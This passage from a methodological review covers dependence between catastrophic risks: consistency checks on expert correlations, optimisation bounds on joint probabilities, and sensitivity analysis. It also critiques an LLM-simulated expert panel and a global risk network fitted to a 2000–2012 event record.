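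The panel chose 15 factors, such as the role of hydrogen, and three possible states for each. It then filled in the cross-impact matrix for a cross-impact balance analysis, the rating method described in the previous section. The matrix requires 1,890 ratings, more than most human panels would tolerate. Each rating also had a confidence level from 1 to 5, which determined how far the rating could vary in 10,000 simulated histories from 2025 to 2050. Further simulated panels picked one of those histories and turned it into numbers for energy models. The transcripts of all the discussions exceed 250,000 words.

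Ross and Ross tested whether the procedure could run from beginning to end, and randomly changed the ratings to check whether scenarios stayed consistent. They report no comparison with a panel of human experts, other language models or what happened in any energy system. Running the simulation 10,000 times reduces the random error in the share of histories in each state, but it doesn't correct errors in the ratings.

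The main problem is that one model plays every expert. If it has learned something false about hydrogen, all five may repeat it, and an argument between them may not bring out the truth. The value of a panel depends on how closely its members' errors are correlated. If that correlation is c, the average of n equally accurate experts is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

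If the correlation between five experts' errors is 0.3, their estimates are worth about as much as those of 2.3 experts with independent errors. If it is 0.9, the equivalent number is only 1.1. Human experts also share errors, since they read the same research and attend the same conferences. A single model playing five roles seems likely to be much closer to 1.1, but Ross and Ross did not measure this.

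The random changes in their analysis don't address this, because they treat the errors in different ratings as independent. The total support for an outcome is the sum of 14 ratings, one from each of the other factors. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 partly cancel, so they typically move the total by about 1.1. If the model is biased towards an outcome and rates all 14 too high by 0.3, the total is 4.2 too high.

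Ross and Ross present the method as an alternative or a supplement to human panels, and allow people to step in at any stage. It could help draft definitions, find missing links and test questions before experts see them. Using it to replace experts would require evidence that its judgements are accurate. A first test could give several language models questions with measured answers, such as the one about Dutch rainfall, and compare the models' errors with each other and with those of human experts.

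## Finding contradictions and measuring how much the answer can move

Experts usually judge the links between events one pair at a time, and their answers can each be plausible even when they can't all be true. Suppose that of 1,000 equally likely futures, 200 contain a war, 200 a breakdown of governance and 100 an engineered pandemic. An expert says that governance breaks down in 75% of the futures with a war and in 90% of those with a pandemic, and that war and the pandemic are independent. By the first two answers, 150 of the 200 futures with a breakdown contain a war and 90 contain a pandemic. Since 150 and 90 add up to 240, at least 40 futures must contain both a war and a pandemic, but there would be only 20 if the two were independent.

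No model can reproduce these answers. The analyst has to find such contradictions, decide with the experts what to change, and then work out how much the result can still vary given the remaining answers.

### Limits on correlations

The same problem arises with correlations. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must lie in the range

0.8 × 0.8 ± √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.64 ± 0.36

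That means at least 0.28. An expert who sees strong links between A and B and between B and C, but none between A and C, has described a combination that cannot occur.

The general condition is that a table of correlations must be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the quantities has a negative variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it can't be negative. If each quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and r is the correlation between A and C, the variance of A − 1.6B + C is

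1 + 2.56 + 1 − 2.56 − 2.56 + 2r = 2r − 0.56

This is negative whenever r is below 0.28. Software can test every set of weights at once by checking that none of the table's eigenvalues is negative.

A correlation table for the Gaussian copula, whose correlations describe normally distributed scores, only has to pass the eigenvalue test. Correlations between yes-or-no events have to meet further conditions. In the example of war, governance breakdown and pandemic, the ordinary correlations of 0.69, 0.58 and 0 pass the eigenvalue test, but counting futures shows that the answers are impossible.

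Even a single correlation can be impossible for yes-or-no events. If p is the smaller of two probabilities and q the larger, the highest possible correlation is

√(p × (1 − q) / (q × (1 − p)))

For events with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.20, the highest possible correlation is about 0.20. The correlation reaches this limit when the rarer event happens only in futures where the more common one also happens. The mildest positive answer on the seven-point verbal scale described earlier means a correlation of 0.33, so every positive answer on the scale is impossible for this pair.

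### Why repairs should go back to the experts

An algorithm can turn an impossible table into a possible one, but there are many ways to do it. If the experts give 0.8, 0.8 and 0, these repairs all produce valid tables:

| Repair | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink all correlations by the same proportion | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Set the negative eigenvalue to zero and rescale | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
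| Keep both strong links | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

If A and C are the scores for war and the pandemic, the choice of repair matters. The probability that both events occur is 0.020 if the correlation is 0 and 0.036 if it is 0.28. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either repair. Only the experts can say whether they exaggerated the strong links or overlooked that B connects A and C. Werner and colleagues accept that adjustments may be necessary, but point out that confidence in the result depends on whether the expert agrees with the adjustments.

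An algorithm can also change answers that didn't contradict each other. In *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models*, Cooney and White (2023) work through a hypothetical elicitation with four quantities. For each pair, the expert gives a concordance probability, which here is the probability that both quantities fall on the same side of their expected values. The expert also says these opinions are worth about as much as ten observations. For the three pairs among the first three quantities, the expert answers 0.60, 0.25 and 0.40, but the fitted model has 0.58, 0.30 and 0.44.

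Cooney and White attribute the rise from 0.25 to 0.30 to the limits that the other correlations place on this one. However, for normally distributed quantities, the expert's answers correspond to correlations of about 0.31, −0.71 and −0.31, which can all hold at once. The model probably moved them because it also allows for error around each answer, and some of the nearby combinations are impossible. The strongest correlation weakened from −0.71 to −0.59, and an expert who saw only the final output wouldn't know it had changed.

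They suggest a good remedy, which is to show the expert, for each pair, the range of values that the expert's other answers allow. If much of the expert's uncertainty falls outside that range, the expert reconsiders. They also suggest showing the expert the fitted distributions and asking whether these look like the expert's beliefs.

The analyst can prevent most contradictions by checking answers during the interview. Salo and colleagues strongly recommend this, because once a large set of answers conflicts, it is hard to tell which are wrong. After the expert in the opening example gives the two answers about governance, the analyst can calculate that the probability of both war and the pandemic must be between 0.04 and 0.10. The answer to the next question, the probability of the pandemic given war, must therefore be between 0.20 and 0.50.

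Werner and colleagues warn that fixing the bounds beforehand can make a question much less intuitive. Fixing them also gives the earliest answers the most influence, as Roponen and Salo's stepwise fitting does. An analyst could instead show the range only after the expert has answered. If the answer falls outside the range, the expert can revise any of the three judgements.

### Finding the lowest and highest risk

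Expert answers that are consistent with each other usually still leave many joint distributions possible. Salo and colleagues treat the probability of each scenario as an unknown and each expert statement as a constraint on those unknowns. An optimisation program then finds the lowest and highest risk consistent with all the constraints.

For the four-event example, the procedure is:

1. List the sixteen combinations of outcomes and give each an unknown probability. None may be negative, and they must sum to 1.
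2. Add the marginals. For instance, the eight combinations that include a war must sum to 0.20.
3. Add whatever the experts say about links. "Governance breaks down in at most half of the futures with a war" means that the probability of both events is at most 0.5 times the probability of war.
4. Choose the quantity of interest, such as the probability that all four events happen.
5. Find its minimum and its maximum.

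Experts can give ranges instead of exact numbers, because each range becomes two constraints. With fixed marginals, every constraint in this example is a plain sum, and the program solves the problem almost instantly. If the marginals are also ranges, a constraint on lift multiplies unknowns together, which makes the optimisation harder.

The same program checks whether the expert's answers are coherent. Before each new question, the analyst uses it to find the minimum and maximum values that the earlier answers allow for the quantity being judged. An answer outside that interval contradicts the earlier ones, and a range that covers the whole interval adds no information.

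The table shows how different judgements narrow the answer in the four-event example. Each row starts from the marginals alone:

| Added judgement | At least one event | All four events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30–0.80 | 0–0.10 |
| No pair has a lift below 1 | 0.30–0.65 | 0–0.10 |
| War and governance breakdown: 0.05–0.09 | 0.31–0.75 | 0–0.09 |
| War and governance breakdown: exactly 0.07 | 0.33–0.73 | 0–0.07 |
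| All six pairs, as in the stressed-period model | 0.45–0.575 | 0–0.035 |

The row for exactly 0.07 is easy to check. The probability of war or governance breakdown is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.33. At best, the pandemic and the technology shock occur only in futures that already include war or governance breakdown, so the probability of at least one catastrophe stays at 0.33. At worst, they occur only in other futures and never together, which raises it to 0.33 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.73.

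Assuming that no two events are negatively dependent lowers the upper limit on the probability of at least one event more than fixing an exact number for one pair does. This is useful because experts can defend a claim about direction more easily than a number. But the assumption has to hold for all six pairs, including those with the technology shock, where it is doubtful.

In the last row, the probability of all four events can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.035, even when the joint probability of every pair is known exactly.

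### A nuclear waste repository

Salo and colleagues illustrate their method with a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel, Belgium. Nine uncertain factors affect whether radioactive material escapes, including earthquakes, the flow of water and the size of cracks in the concrete. Seven of the factors have two possible outcomes and the other two have three, giving 1,152 scenarios. For each scenario, an earlier model of the site gave the probability that people receive a radiation dose above a safety limit. In one scenario with an earthquake stronger than the design allows for, that probability was 0.678.

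They then calculated the highest overall probability of exceeding the limit as they added information:

| Information | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| Ranges for the marginal probabilities | 0.576 |
| Plus ranges for the lift between linked factors | 0.571 |
| Plus near-independence of six factors | 0.427 |

In the second step, for example, a major earthquake made rapid decay of the barriers 1.6 to 7.0 times as likely. The third step required every lift between the six factors that have no cause in the model to be from 0.995 to 1.005.

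Describing the known links lowered the limit by only 0.005, while ruling out other links lowered it by 0.144. Salo and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the many tight constraints in the third step. The reduced limit therefore depends heavily on the assumption of near-independence, and it would be unreliable if the six factors shared an unsuspected cause.

They stress that these numbers are illustrative and are not an assessment of the actual site's safety. The limits are not absolute, because the ranges for the marginals run only from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the earlier model, and a true value could lie outside them.

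### The argument for conservative estimates

Salo and colleagues want the estimate to be conservative, meaning that the true risk may be lower but not higher. Their main reason is that wrongly declaring a repository safe may cause irreversible damage, while wrongly declaring it unsafe only leads to spending on unnecessary protection.

This argument works well for a regulator who has to approve or reject one facility. It is weaker for a government with a limited budget and many risks, because money spent on an exaggerated risk can't be spent on a real one. And if analysts use the worst case for some risks but a best estimate for others, they can't compare the risks.

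With several catastrophes, it may also be unclear which joint distribution is conservative. Given only the marginals, the probability of at least one event is highest if no two events ever coincide, while the probability of all of them is highest if they are nested, meaning that each rarer event occurs only when the more likely ones do. No single model is the worst case for both, so the analyst has to decide first which outcome the estimate should guard against.

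### Choosing a single distribution

Some uses need one number, such as a calculation of expected harm. The analyst then has to pick something inside the range. With the four marginals and a joint probability of 0.07 for war and governance breakdown, three methods give very different results:

| Method | All four events | At least one event |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.0021 | 0.578 |
| Worst case | 0.07 | 0.73 |
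| Equal weights on four structures | 0.018 | 0.535 |

The maximum entropy method picks the distribution that spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. Here it keeps the link between war and governance breakdown and makes everything else independent, so the probability of all four events is 0.07 × 0.10 × 0.30. For quantities such as deaths or losses, the equivalent is a minimally informative copula, which satisfies the experts' statements while staying as close as possible to independence. Werner and colleagues describe versions that start from a rank correlation or from the expected value of a function of the two quantities. Experts can relate such an expected value more easily to things they observe, such as the failure times of two machine parts.

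Maximum entropy adds no dependence beyond what someone has asserted, and any two analysts with the same judgements will get the same answer. But if nobody asked the panel about a link, the method treats it as if the panel had answered "independent". A panel that ran out of time after the first pair would therefore produce a reassuring figure of 0.0021. A minimally informative copula based on a rank correlation also has no tail dependence, so it will understate the probability of joint extremes if a common shock affects the real quantities.

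The worst case avoids that danger. It suits decisions where underestimating the risk would be far worse than overestimating it, and it needs no further assumptions. But the distribution may be absurd. A probability of 0.07 that all four events occur means that every future with both a war and a breakdown also contains a pandemic and a technology shock.

The remaining method puts a probability on each plausible structure and averages the results. The row in the table gives equal weight to four models: the stressed period, the common factor, the common shock, and one that links only war and governance breakdown. This method uses what the experts know about causes, and later evidence can change the weights. But the weights require another judgement, and a single structure can dominate the average. The common shock model accounts for about 64% of the average of 0.018. Cutting its weight from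 a quarter to a tenth, and splitting the rest equally among the other three models, lowers the average to 0.012.

A prior that looks neutral can make strong correlations unlikely. Cooney and White discuss a standard prior that treats all valid correlation tables as equally likely. With two quantities, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, but as more are added, strong correlations in one part of the table rule out more of the possible values elsewhere, so each correlation tends to be closer to zero. The standard deviation of each correlation falls from 0.58 for two quantities to 0.30 for ten and 0.17 for 33, the number of risks in the World Economic Forum's survey. An analyst who used this prior for a long list of risks would be assuming weak links without having decided to. Cooney and White cancel the prior's effect with a correction term.

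For joint catastrophes, averaging over possible causal structures seems the best way to get a central estimate, because experts can usually say something about causes even when they can't judge the probability of three events occurring together. Maximum entropy is a sensible check, and a large gap between the two estimates shows that the result depends heavily on assumptions about structure. The analyst should publish the full range alongside either estimate.

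### Varying one choice at a time

An optimiser's range shows how far the answer could move, but not which assumption moves it. To find out, the analyst can start from one model and separately change the strength of the links, the membership of the cluster and the form of the model. They keep the marginals, the window and the event definitions fixed, since changing those too would hide the effect of dependence.

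The analyst can vary the strength of dependence in the stressed-period model by shrinking or widening the gap between each event's probability with stress and without it. Halving every gap lowers the probability of breakdown given a war from 0.35 to 0.24, and widening every gap by 50% raises it to 0.54. The analyst should base the smallest and largest gaps on the experts' own uncertainty.

To test how much the answer depends on which events are included, the analyst leaves out one event at a time, as in the section on clusters. Adding a candidate event is worth testing in the same way. According to Salo and colleagues, a new factor is unlikely to help if its outcome makes no difference to the harm in any scenario, or if a factor already in the model determines that outcome.

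To test how the form of dependence affects the answer, the analyst switches to a common factor or a common shock and adjusts it until the joint probability of war and governance breakdown is again 0.07. Without that adjustment, the answer could also change because the strength of dependence had changed.

| Change | All four events | At least one event |
|---|---|---|
| None (stressed-period model) | 0.0095 | 0.520 |
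| Strength | 0.0027–0.026 | 0.434–0.576 |
| Membership | 0.0039–0.0048 | 0.540–0.563 |
| Form | 0.014–0.045 | 0.504–0.537 |

The strength of dependence has the most effect on the probability of at least one event. For the probability of all four events, changing the form of dependence raises it most and changing the strength lowers it most. An analyst with time for one more expert session should probably spend it on strength if the probability of at least one event matters, and on whether a single shock could trigger all four if the probability of all four matters.

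The last step combines the extremes. With a common shock and the stronger link (0.54), the probability of all four events is 0.095, which is close to the ceiling of 0.10 and more than twice what either change produces alone. With the weaker link and the technology shock outside the cluster, the probability is 0.002.

### Perturbing an expert matrix

Another approach is to vary each judgement according to the experts' stated confidence in it. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross 2026, not yet peer reviewed) does this with the cross-impact matrix that Ross and Ross obtained by having a language model simulate five experts on Germany's energy transition. The aim is to find outcomes that look negligible under the panel's central ratings but become possible if some ratings are wrong.

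Each simulated history runs from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. At each step, the program replaces every rating with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the panel's rating, and cuts off draws beyond −3 and 3. The spread depends on the panel's confidence in that rating, and Ross and Ross give standard deviations of 0.2 for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest. Ross multiplies the spread by 1 in 2025, 2 in 2030 and so on up to 6 in 2050, because the panel's judgements are less reliable for the distant future.

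Of 500 simulated histories, 2.8% ended with high emissions. In the other sets of simulations, which used the central ratings or fixed variations of them and added random shocks, the share was zero or close to it. Someone who read only the central results would have dismissed high emissions, even though they are consistent with the panel's doubts.

The 2.8% represents only 14 histories, so the 99% interval for the true share is wide, from about 1.4% to 5.4%. More importantly, the increase can't be attributed to the uncertain ratings alone, because Ross also added two kinds of random shock to these simulations. The closest comparison had both kinds, but one was larger and less persistent than in these simulations. Ross acknowledges that each set of simulations differs from the others in several ways and reports no full sensitivity analysis. A cleaner test would keep the shocks identical and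 change only whether the ratings are redrawn.

The growing spread should also be tested separately. By 2050, a rating with the lowest confidence has a standard deviation of 9, on a scale that runs only from −3 to 3. If the panel's rating were 0, about 74% of the draws would land on one of the two ends. Most results would then be either "strongly promotes" or "strongly hinders", picked at random, which is a much more extreme assumption than that the effect is unknown.

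Ross states that the shares are frequencies in a simulation, not probabilities of real outcomes. The method is still useful for deciding which ratings to check first. If an outcome appears only when the ratings vary, the analyst can look up which ratings changed in those histories and ask the experts about them.

A catastrophe modeller could perturb lifts or conditional probabilities in the same way, but would have to discard or repair every draw that is not consistent with any joint distribution. The draws should also allow for errors that the judgements share. Ross's draws and those of Ross and Ross do not, because they are independent.

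### When the uncertainty doesn't matter

A wide range is a problem only if different values within it would lead to different decisions. Salo and colleagues compare the range with the highest risk the decision maker will tolerate. The system is safe enough if the whole range lies below that limit, and not safe enough if the whole range lies above it. If the limit falls inside the range, the analyst needs more information.

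The same rule works for a decision about spending. Suppose an emergency reserve costs 1 unit and prevents 2.5 units of harm if at least one of the four events happens. It is worth buying if the probability of at least one event is above 0.40. With the marginals alone, that probability can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80, so the decision is unclear. Adding the joint probability of war and governance breakdown raises the lower limit only to 0.33. Adding the joint probabilities of all six pairs raises it to 0.45, so the reserve is worth its cost under every distribution that fits the judgements. The experts can then stop giving judgements, even though the probability could still be 0.45 or 0.57.

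A second reserve also costs 1 unit, but helps only if all four events happen. If it would prevent 20 units of harm, it is worth buying only if the probability of all four exceeds 0.05. With all six pairs, the upper limit is 0.035, so it isn't worth buying. If it would prevent 100 units, the threshold is 0.01, which lies inside the range, and further work on pairs can't settle whether to buy it. The analyst would have to ask about combinations of three or four events, or about common shocks.

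To compare two plans, the analyst should calculate the range of the difference between them rather than compare their separate ranges. Suppose two plans cost the same, and if at least one event happens, the first prevents 3 units of harm and the second prevents 2. If the probability of at least one event is between 0.33 and 0.73, the first plan's expected benefit is between 0.99 and 2.19 units and the second's is between 0.66 and 1.46. The same probability applies to both plans, so the first is better by between 0.33 and 0.73 units, even though their separate ranges overlap.

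## Fitting an expert-drawn risk network to a record of events

Expert judgements can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, so checking them requires a record of which risks occurred and when. Szymanski, Lin and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States built such a record for 50 global risks and used it to test a network of links that experts had drawn (*Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, 2013; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2015). They found that the links improved the model's fit to the record by a small but statistically significant amount. Contagion between risks is only one possible explanation for the improvement.

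### The survey and the record

The risks come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2013*, an earlier edition of the annual survey described in the section on clusters. They include severe income disparity, cyber attacks, vulnerability to pandemics and the militarization of space. More than 1,000 experts scored each risk from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to occur within ten years, and named up to ten pairs of risks that influence each other.

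Szymanski and colleagues linked two risks if at least one expert had named the pair. This produced 515 links, or 42% of the 1,225 possible pairs, so the average risk is linked to about 21 others. The links have no direction, so if an expert thought that a financial crisis could cause unemployment, the model also lets unemployment cause a financial crisis.

To build the record of events, the researchers searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia. They marked each risk as active or inactive in every month from January 2000 to December 2012. Fifty risks over 156 months gave 7,800 data points.

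### Three processes and three parameters

In the model, an inactive risk can start by itself or because an active neighbour sets it off, and an active risk can end. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to fires in a city, where some houses catch fire by themselves and others catch it from burning neighbours, but the time it takes to rebuild doesn't depend on the neighbours.

The model first converts each risk's average score to a number p between 0 and 1, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. If n of the risk's neighbours were active last month, the probability that it starts this month is

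1 − (1 − p)^(α + β × n)

and the probability that an active risk continues for another month is

1 − (1 − p)^γ

The first formula is a noisy-OR, with internal causes as the background term. The parameters α, β and γ set the strength of internal starts, contagion and persistence, and are the same for all 50 risks. The record is too short to estimate a separate rate for every risk and link, so the experts' scores supply the differences between risks.

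Szymanski and colleagues chose the three values that made the record most probable. The monthly values are 0.00304 for α, 0.00117 for β and 3.56 for γ, according to Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point*, a follow-up by the same group. They imply these rates:

| Average expert score | Chance of starting within a year, no active neighbours | Chance of starting within a year, seven active neighbours | Average duration |
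|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 3 months |
| 3 | 2.5% | 8.9% | 12 months |
| 4 | 4.9% | 17% | 139 months |

Seven active neighbours is about the long-run average in the fitted model.

The experts scored only how likely each risk was, but the model also uses that score to set how long the risk lasts, as the last column shows. A risk with a score of 4 starts about five times as often as one with a score of 2 and lasts about fifty times as long. The model therefore can't represent a risk that starts often and ends quickly, such as a brief cyber attack.

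Szymanski and colleagues also tested whether a risk ends sooner when more of its neighbours are inactive, as it should if simultaneous crises prolong each other. The best-fitting size for this effect was zero. This is some evidence against that common assumption, although the record contains few crises to test it on.

### What the links add

The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the record. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that exact record, so a value closer to zero means a better fit.

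| Model | Expert scores | Links | Fitted parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Yes | Those the experts named | 3 | −415.6 |
| Disconnected | Yes | None | 2 | −420.1 |
| Uniform | No | Equal influence between risks | 3 | −437.1 |

The disconnected model is the network model with β set to zero, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare them. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood:

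2 × (420.1 − 415.6) = 9.0

If the links had no effect, a statistic this large would occur about 0.3% of the time. The record is about 90 times as probable under the network model as under the disconnected one.

The experts' scores matter much more than the links. The network and uniform models have the same number of fitted parameters, but their log-likelihoods differ by 21.5. The disconnected model, which has no contagion, has a log-likelihood 17 higher than the uniform model's.

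Only a few of the 7,800 data points provide information about contagion, because in most months a risk stayed as it was. The published results allow a rough estimate of how many starts the record contains. In the disconnected model, the best value of α on a ten-year scale is 0.91, and changing it to 1 lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.08. With n starts in the record, the drop would be about 0.0046 × n, which implies roughly twenty starts, or between ten and thirty allowing for rounding.

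An α of 1 would mean that a risk's converted score equals its probability of starting within ten years. Szymanski and colleagues therefore call the experts' averages "excellent estimates" of those probabilities. With about twenty starts, however, the record would also be consistent with any α from about 0.6 to 1.35, so the true rates could be anywhere from 40% lower to 35% higher than the scores imply.

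The case for the links also depends on what counts as a data point. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common test of whether an extra parameter is worth including, the statistic must exceed the natural logarithm of the number of data points. For 7,800 points the threshold is 8.96, and the statistic, at 9.0, is barely above it. If only the twenty or so starts count as data, the threshold is about 3, and the statistic is well above it.

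### From links to coupling strengths

In the fitted model, an eighth active neighbour raises a risk's chance of starting that month by only about 10%. The number of active risks in the simulations has a standard deviation of 3.7, compared with at most about 3.0 if the same risks were independent. Averaged over all pairs, this means two risks are active in the same month about 3% or 4% more often than if they were independent (a lift of 1.03 or 1.04). Niu and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of all starts to neighbours, which is compatible with these small effects because a typical risk has many neighbours.

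Szymanski and colleagues also tried giving more weight to links that more experts had named. This fitted the record no better than treating all links alike, so they kept the unweighted model. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the group, describes the unweighted model as significantly better.

A modeller should therefore not use the number of experts who name a link as its coupling strength. Many experts may name a link just because it comes easily to mind. The same caution applies to the Forum's 2026 map. But the result doesn't show that all links are equally strong, because with about twenty starts and 515 links, most links could not have shown any effect, and the test could easily have missed large differences. The modeller still has to ask experts about strength directly.

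The comparison also doesn't show that the experts linked the right pairs. If any active risk made every other risk slightly more likely to start, a model with 42% of the pairs linked would probably still beat one with no links. A better test would keep the experts' scores, rearrange the links at random many times, and see how often the random networks fit as well as the experts' network. Niu and colleagues say the group compared its model with 60 alternatives, but the ones they describe do not include randomly rearranged networks.

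### Hindsight and coding

The experts answered the survey after almost all the events in the record had happened. Their scores covered the next ten years, but the researchers compared them with events from the previous thirteen. The Wharton School's *World Seen as More at Risk from Markets and Mother Nature* (2013) connects the survey's results to the lingering financial crisis and increasingly common extreme weather. Income disparity and chronic fiscal imbalances received the highest likelihood scores.

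Hindsight could also affect the links. Experts who had just watched a banking crisis lead to a government debt crisis would naturally link the two. The network would then fit the record because the experts remembered the sequence, so the fit would not show that they could have predicted it.

Szymanski nevertheless said in a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute press release, *Rensselaer Researchers Model Global Risk Across Multiple Systems* (2015), that the experts predict the probabilities of risks very precisely, and that the separate internal and external probabilities are so stable that experts needn't reassess them every year. In the first claim, he treats a match with past events as a prediction. Later fits cast some doubt on the second. In Niu and colleagues' 2017 comparison, the monthly value of β rose from 0.00117 for the 2013 network to 0.00303 for the 2017 one, although the list of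 risks had also changed.

The researchers also decided themselves when each risk was active, and the 2013 paper does not report a second, independent coding. Niu and colleagues' 2018 paper lists some of the rules for an updated version of the record. Income disparity counts as active when the richest 1% of Americans receive more than 20% of total income. Unemployment counts as high at 7.5% in the United States and 9.5% in the European Union. The "War on Terror" ends in 2007, when the British government stopped using the phrase.

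Each rule is defensible, but a different threshold could move a start by months or years. Some data are annual, and the researchers applied each year's figure to all twelve months. A condition that began in August would appear to start in January, perhaps just before another risk that actually came first. Some definitions also overlap. Failure of global governance includes the failure to resolve wars, so a single war can activate two linked risks. This won't count as contagion in the model if both start in the same month, because only risks active in the previous month can set off others. It may count if the coder dates one slightly later.

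### The financial crisis as a common shock

Many economic risks became active around 2008. Niu and colleagues describe a chain in which the collapse of the American housing bubble led to the mortgage crisis, then to high unemployment and the European debt crisis. At least part of that chain is surely real, but a common shock that affected several risks after different delays would produce a similar sequence. Because the model has no common shocks, several risks becoming active at around the same time can be attributed in the model only to chance or contagion.

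A few starts could account for the network model's whole advantage of 4.5 in log-likelihood. When ten of a risk's neighbours are active, the network model assigns a start about 1.94 times the probability that the disconnected model does, so each such start adds 0.66 to the advantage. Seven of them would add 4.6, which would be enough if the gains and losses on the remaining starts cancelled out.

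The likelihood-ratio test also assumes that starts in the same month are independent, given which risks were active the month before. If starts tended to come in groups of three with a shared cause, the test would count the same evidence about three times. Dividing the test statistic of 9.0 by three gives 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The researchers could have checked this by leaving out 2007–2009, or by adding a shock that raises every risk's chance of starting in those years, but they report neither check.

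### Lasting conditions and events that never happened

Income disparity is the most harmful risk in the fitted network. In simulations it is active 90% of the time, followed by chronic fiscal imbalances at 68% and rising greenhouse gas emissions at 64%. It also has the highest "contagion potential", the average number of other risks that a risk would set off if it were the only one active and no other risk could start on its own.

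These rankings follow largely from the experts' scores. Suppose two risks have the same neighbours, all of which are scored 3. If one risk is scored 4 and the other 3, the first has almost twelve times the contagion potential, because the model makes it last much longer. The four highest-scored risks are also among the five most contagious, in the same order.

The record contains little direct evidence of what a lasting condition causes, because it includes few months without that condition for comparison. Income disparity seems contagious mainly because the model gives it the same β as every other risk. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that treating chronic and sporadic risks separately might make the model more accurate.

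They also simulated cascades in which every start after the first had to come from a neighbouring risk. A cascade that began with a water supply crisis had more than a 1% chance of lasting over 10,000 months, or more than eight centuries. This estimate extrapolates from thirteen years of data and assumes that nobody would cut a link or repair the system in all that time.

For catastrophes, the more serious gap is that some of the 50 risks, such as unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology, had never happened. The model still gives their links the strength it estimated from risks that had happened. A modeller who added great-power war or an engineered pandemic to this network would be making the same assumption, which could not be tested against the record from 2000 to 2012.

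### What the noise test shows

Szymanski and colleagues tested how sensitive their model was to noise in the experts' scores. They made ten sets of scores by randomly moving each average by up to one standard deviation, and refitted the model to each. The parameters stayed within 1.4% of their original values, the average number of active risks within 3%, and the log-likelihood within 1%.

The model is therefore stable if the errors in the scores are random and unrelated. The test doesn't cover an error that many experts share, such as giving too much weight to recent events. It also leaves the links and the record unchanged, so it can't reveal the effects of wrong links or doubtful coding.

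The authors describe these changes as small compared with the differences between models. They are small compared with the difference between the network and the uniform model, but 1% of 415.6 is about 4.2, almost as much as the 4.5 that separates the network from the disconnected model. Noise in the scores may move both log-likelihoods together and leave the gap between them unchanged. To check this, the authors would have had to refit the disconnected model to the same ten sets of scores and compare the gaps.

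### How long a record the model needs

Some of the same researchers later studied how much data the method needs. In *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* (2017), Lin, Moussawi and colleagues simulated fires in an artificial city of 56 houses, so they knew the true parameters. They then tried to recover those parameters from records of 100 to 6,400 time steps, using 50 simulated histories of each length.

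The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the record's length, so halving it took about four times as much data. The error was also smaller when fires were more frequent, which supports judging how informative a record is by the number of fire starts rather than the number of months.

The parameters for internal starts and contagion were the hardest to recover. An observer sees that a house is burning but often can't tell whether the fire started inside or spread from next door. If the estimate of one parameter is too high and the other too low, the model can still predict about the right number of fires. The same trade-off makes it hard to tell how much of the clustering in the global risk network is due to contagion.

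Even with 6,400 steps, the typical error in the city's internal parameter was about 7%. By the square-root rule, it would be about 42% with 156 steps, the length of the global risk record. Fires in the simulated city were also more frequent than starts in that record, so the real error could well be larger.

Lin and colleagues then applied the method to the risk network. They treated the fitted parameters as true, generated artificial records of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, and recovered the parameters 125 times for each length. Longer records gave more consistent predictions of how many risks would start. This shows how precise the method is if the model is right, but it can't test whether real risks behave as the model assumes, because the artificial records came from the model itself. A more revealing test would be to simulate a world with common shocks and no contagion, fit the network model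 to it, and see whether β came out above zero.

### Later editions of the survey

The 2017 edition of the Forum's survey had only 30 risks, with 275 links between them. The share of possible pairs with a link rose from 42% to 63%. Niu and colleagues found that neighbouring risks accounted for a slightly larger share of risk starts than in 2013. They also found that economic risks had become less frequent, while terrorist attacks and large-scale migration had become more frequent.

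Their 2018 paper covers all five editions from 2013 to 2017 and extends the record to the end of 2016. It shows how much the results depend on the list of risks. Severe income disparity, the most contagious risk in the 2013 network, is absent from the lists for 2015 to 2017. Rising greenhouse gas emissions became part of a broader category of man-made environmental catastrophes. The 2013, 2015 and 2017 networks were also denser than those of 2014 and 2016. Changes in the survey probably explain much of this pattern, since the world's risks are unlikely to have become more and less connected in alternate years.

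Niu and colleagues, again using records that the model generated, put the error in the fitted starting rate at less than 20% for each edition after discarding the third of the simulations with the largest errors. Their figure also combines internal starts and contagion in one parameter, so it does not show errors in the split between them, which Lin and colleagues had found hardest to estimate.

Niu and colleagues also compare the two models with the original record. To include every month of real data, the range around the model's average had to extend 1.82 standard deviations for the network and 2.67 for the model without links. They take this as evidence for the network. But if the 156 months were independent and normally distributed, the most extreme would usually lie about 2.7 standard deviations from the average, close to the figure for the model without links. The months aren't independent,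 because active risks tend to stay active, so neither figure means much without a simulation of how far the extremes usually reach.

### The missing test on later events

None of these papers reports the fairest test, which would fit the model to one period and measure how well it predicts another. *Long-term Failure Prediction based on an ARP Model of Global Risk Network*, a conference abstract by Lin, Moussawi and colleagues, announces long-term predictions but does not compare them with later events. Niu and colleagues simulated the twelve months after their record ended, but compared the results with other simulations from the same model.

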